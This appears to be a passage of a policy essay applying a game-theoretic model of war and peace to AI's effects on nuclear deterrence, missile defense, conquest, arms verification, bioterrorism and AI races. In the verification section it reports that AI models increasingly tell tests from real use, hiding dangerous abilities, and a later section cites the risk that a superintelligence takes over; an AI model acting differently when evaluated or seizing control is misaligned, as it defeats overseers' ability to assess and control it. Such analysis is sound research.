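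Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more doubtful. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they point out that seawater blocks radar and that submarines are getting quieter while the oceans get noisier. Submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay out for long. The defender can jam sensors or mislead searchers with recordings of a submarine. A single submarine that escaped might carry 200 warheads.

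Missile trucks are probably easier to find. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. But even a defender far behind in AI can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

The dispute is partly about how fast undersea sensing will improve. Winter-Levy cites researcher Tom Stefanick's forecast that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Twenty years of ordinary progress would then take two. By 2040 the science would be about fifty years beyond the level it would normally have reached by the time America's next submarines retired.

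A state would still have to build the satellites and drones, and its rivals would see them and respond. But as Winter-Levy notes, rivals might not notice if a state got much better at analyzing data it already had. This suggests that missile trucks are more likely than submarines to lose their security suddenly.

### Could missile defense stop the rest?

An attacker with good missile defenses would not have to destroy every enemy weapon. But if one submarine fired 200 warheads and the defenses stopped 95 percent of them, ten would still get through.

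Such defenses are also expensive. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. The attacker can add cheap decoys, which the defender has to tell from real warheads within minutes.

Pimpale expects AI to change these economics. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always outpace the defender. If interceptors cost $100,000, the advantage would reverse. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs only about tenfold, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile.

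Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. Eliminating all of that would reduce total costs by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs, mostly manufacturing, by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that much of this remaining spending is also on engineering work, and that parts are expensive mainly because of testing and small production runs.

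A country that could no longer rely on missiles might find other ways to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists torpedoes aimed at coastal cities, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled in beforehand. But it also notes that defenses only have to stop the weapons that survive the first strike.

How much retaliation is enough to deter an attack is a political question. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between strategists who think a few surviving weapons make victory meaningless and others who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If leaders take the second view, AI could weaken deterrence by reducing the damage they expect from retaliation, long before it made possible a strike that destroys every weapon.

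In the model, a weapon that finds submarines would raise m and lower the cost of war. Two nuclear states that had been safe under the Pyrrhic victory condition could then go to war. In the worked example, their total welfare would fall from 25 to at most 15.5, no matter how strong offense became.

### The price of keeping a deterrent

Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attacks even if the attacker had AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but warn that fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

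Countermeasures also cost money. The model takes the damage from war as given, but nuclear states must build submarines and missiles to be able to inflict it, and must build more as rivals get better at finding them. If AI helps rivals find these weapons, it could make peace more expensive even if no state became able to disarm another.

RAND, an American research organization, held workshops on this problem and warned that even modestly better missile tracking might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security", as Government Executive (2018) reported.

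Frightened governments may also take more risks with the weapons they have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes nuclear powers moving toward hair-trigger alert and treating ambiguous signals as possible attacks. They could also automate retaliation so that it would happen even if their leaders were dead, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers who proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system for this purpose. It also describes how a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

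Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed when they are more confident in their second-strike forces. If so, advances in finding submarines would be dangerous partly because a state that lost confidence in its submarines would be more likely to use AI in these ways.

### Would automation make conquest pay?

Bressler and colleagues do not discuss how automation would affect μ, the value of a conquered country to its conqueror, but their model suggests reasons why μ might rise or fall.

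Brooks argued that occupiers have trouble profiting from skilled workers. If AI and robots ran the mines, farms and factories, a conqueror could keep production going without willing workers. AI surveillance could also reduce the number of soldiers needed to control the population.

But machines are easy to wreck, so a retreating government could destroy its data centers and erase its software, leaving the conqueror with little more than land and buildings. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, could ruin the factories that make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and with them much of what makes the island valuable. A conqueror with better AI might also have little use for its victim's software, or could steal it without a war.

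As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose a conqueror can secure half of the income that depends on people's work and 90 percent of all other income.

| Situation | Share of income from people's work | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 0.66 |
| After automation | 20% | 0.82 |
| After automation, but the defender destroys half of the income from everything else | 20% | 0.46 |

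Automation could raise μ above 0.71, the minimum at which a decisive war could improve on the most expensive peace in the worked example, but sabotage could lower μ again.

A nuclear first strike could also destroy what the attacker hoped to gain. In the worked example, a conquered country worth less than 28 percent of the conqueror's own would not repay the cost of the war, even if the victim could not retaliate. Pimpale argues that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would make a first strike less horrifying but more tempting.

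The people of the conquered country might fare worse even as μ rose. Past occupiers had some reason to keep the population fed and working, but a conqueror who didn't need workers wouldn't have it.

### Arms that also have civilian uses

In the model, arms are pure waste except in war, whereas AI systems can also design drugs and write software. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage calls AI "definitionally dual use" because it is an ability to solve many different problems.

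The worked example changes considerably if half of what each state spends on arms comes back as civilian benefits, including in a year when the state plans a surprise attack.

| Offensive advantage (m) | Deterrent arms level if arms are pure waste | Total welfare | Deterrent arms level if half the spending comes back | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 23.5 | 0.08 | 24.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 21.0 | 0.13 | 23.7 |
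| 1 | Peace cannot hold | 13.5 | 0.26 | 22.4 |

Peace can now last until m reaches 1.2 instead of 0.72. Arms reduce consumption less, so the feedback loop that drives up arms spending is weaker.

The case for a decisive war is also weaker with AI-enabled weapons. A state that conquered its only rival would still want what its own data centers produce, so it would keep most of them and save only the purely military part of its spending.

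For most countries that saving would be small. If two equal states each spend 2.5 percent of their resources on arms, the current world average, ending their rivalry saves them a combined 5 percent of one state's resources each period. For war to beat peace under the inequality, all the losses from war would have to total less than that. In the worked example, losing a tenth of the conquered country's value would be too much. A shift toward offense today would therefore replace a peace with fairly low arms spending, but the U-shape argument depends on that spending being high.

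An AI race could raise the burden, but even if the burden reached 10 percent, the losses from war would have to stay below 20 percent of one state's resources in every period.

A drawback of dual use is that governments cannot easily tell whether a rival's new data center will serve hospitals or an air force. Brundage warns that this could lead them to assume the worst about each other's progress and intentions.

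### Weapons that are hard to count

In the model, each state sees its rival's arms before deciding whether to attack. Satellites can photograph tanks and missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both may expect to win.

Even a full inspection might not reveal everything an AI system can do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities in their own systems. Foreign inspectors would find those abilities harder to detect.

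The worked example shows how much such doubt could reduce welfare. Suppose both governments think m is 0.5 but fear that a secret advance has raised it to 0.7. To be safe, each would spend 20% of its resources on arms instead of 7%. Their total welfare would fall from 23.5 to 21.0, even if nobody had made such an advance.

Chips and data centers are easier to count than software, so an agreement could start with them. But inspectors who counted a country's chips would not know what it was running on them, and a better program could quickly make the same chips far more dangerous. Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, with audits that respect each country's own security and sovereignty. He thinks such a system would cost very little compared with current AI investment, though it is progressing more slowly than AI.

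Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI could also monitor arms control agreements, and perhaps allow governments to make binding commitments. In the model, binding commitments would be worth more than any change in m, because two states could then disarm and receive the full 25.

### Attackers with no country to lose

In the model, a state that attacks and loses gives up all its future income. A terrorist group has no territory or tax revenue to lose, and its victims may not know whom to threaten.

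AI could give such groups abilities that once required a government. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Brundage expects that models good enough to help design a pathogen will spread much faster than effective safeguards.

Small risks add up when there are many possible attackers. If 1,000 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one such attack is about 10 percent. If AI made each group ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 63 percent.

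The right-hand side of the U, where greater offensive advantage improves welfare, disappears in this kind of conflict because no single war can remove every group that might one day obtain a pathogen. Conquering another country may also create new enemies among its people. Union might help somewhat, since a single government could police dangerous technology without negotiating with others. Cooperation between separate states might also help, and it would not require a war.

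### A victory that lasts too long

In the model, victory ends anarchy forever, but Qin's empire fell 15 years after its final conquest. AI might have helped it survive. In the model's terms, its survival would have been an improvement, because a longer peace has more time to make up for the war's losses.

AI could also make a bad government permanent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. If machines did more of their work, a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to watch their populations, suppress dissent and concentrate power.

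How long a tyranny lasts matters a great deal to anyone who cares about future generations. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, a tyranny that does 1 unit of harm each year does an expected total of about 17 units if it has a 5 percent chance each year of ending, and 100 units if it never ends.

The victor might also lose control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries racing to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may neglect safety to get there first, and that such an AI might take over and become the "hierarch" itself. In the worked example, a 15 percent chance of losing control would make even certain victory worse than peace, if losing control would leave the winner with nothing. It would also endanger countries that had taken no part in the race.

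### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Some writers believe that a modest lead in AI could make one country dominant. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that once AI can do AI research, the leading country's systems could improve themselves quickly, and a lead of months might become a military advantage that normally takes decades to build. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

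Such a lead would change the balance of power rather than m, so the state that fell behind would have no reason to welcome it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a technical lead would bring political control. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 but did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. It later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan against far weaker opponents. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. To use such a lead, a president would also have to trust an untested system enough to risk the country on it.

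A lead might not last, either. Brundage cites findings that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting their systems against skilled government hackers. A rival could steal a model, but would still need enough chips to run it.

These objections are strongest if AI's military effects unfold over many years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could open a dangerous gap before other states had time to adapt. But armies take time to adopt new tools. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

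### Threatening to stop a rival's AI project

A government that expects a rival to become dominant may prefer to act first, like the declining state in Fearon's 1995 article.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Governments that expected their projects to fail would have little reason to race.

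Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why the threat might not work. Cyberattacks may be too weak to stop a project, and bombing the data centers of a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. But they might accept the risk of nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States did during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

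Timing makes the threat of sabotage harder to use. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only early, because a rival with a large enough lead has already trained the dangerous systems. But early on, governments have the least evidence that a project is dangerous, so they could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The other route is a treaty that limits AI computing for military research, or the satellites and interceptors that threaten second-strike forces. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, because only the weaker side would gain. That seems too pessimistic if the leading country fears losing control of its AI or provoking a preventive attack.

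### Steering technology toward defense

Governments and companies can also influence which technologies arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued for accelerating defensive technology and called the idea "d/acc".

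The U-shape model supports this approach, since welfare is highest when defense is strong. In the worked example, moving m from 0.7 to 0.25 raises total welfare from 21.0 to 24.5, and no shift toward offense produces a comparable gain. This part of the argument also holds up well when AI changes the other conditions, because the benefit of strong defense does not depend on conquest being profitable or the victor governing well.

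But a technology people call defensive can make attacks easier. Missile defense protects cities, but it lets a state strike first with less fear of retaliation. The safest defensive technologies make a country harder to hurt without making it safer for that country to attack others. Vaccines, early detection of new diseases, and repairs to software that runs hospitals and power stations fit this description fairly well. Lalwani also recommends checking nuclear command systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit.

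A program that funds only the search for software flaws may backfire. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that better search tools can help attackers at first, so the program should also fund fixing the flaws quickly.

Defensive work such as vaccinating people or repairing the power grid is easier to start than a treaty, because a country can do it without its rival's agreement.
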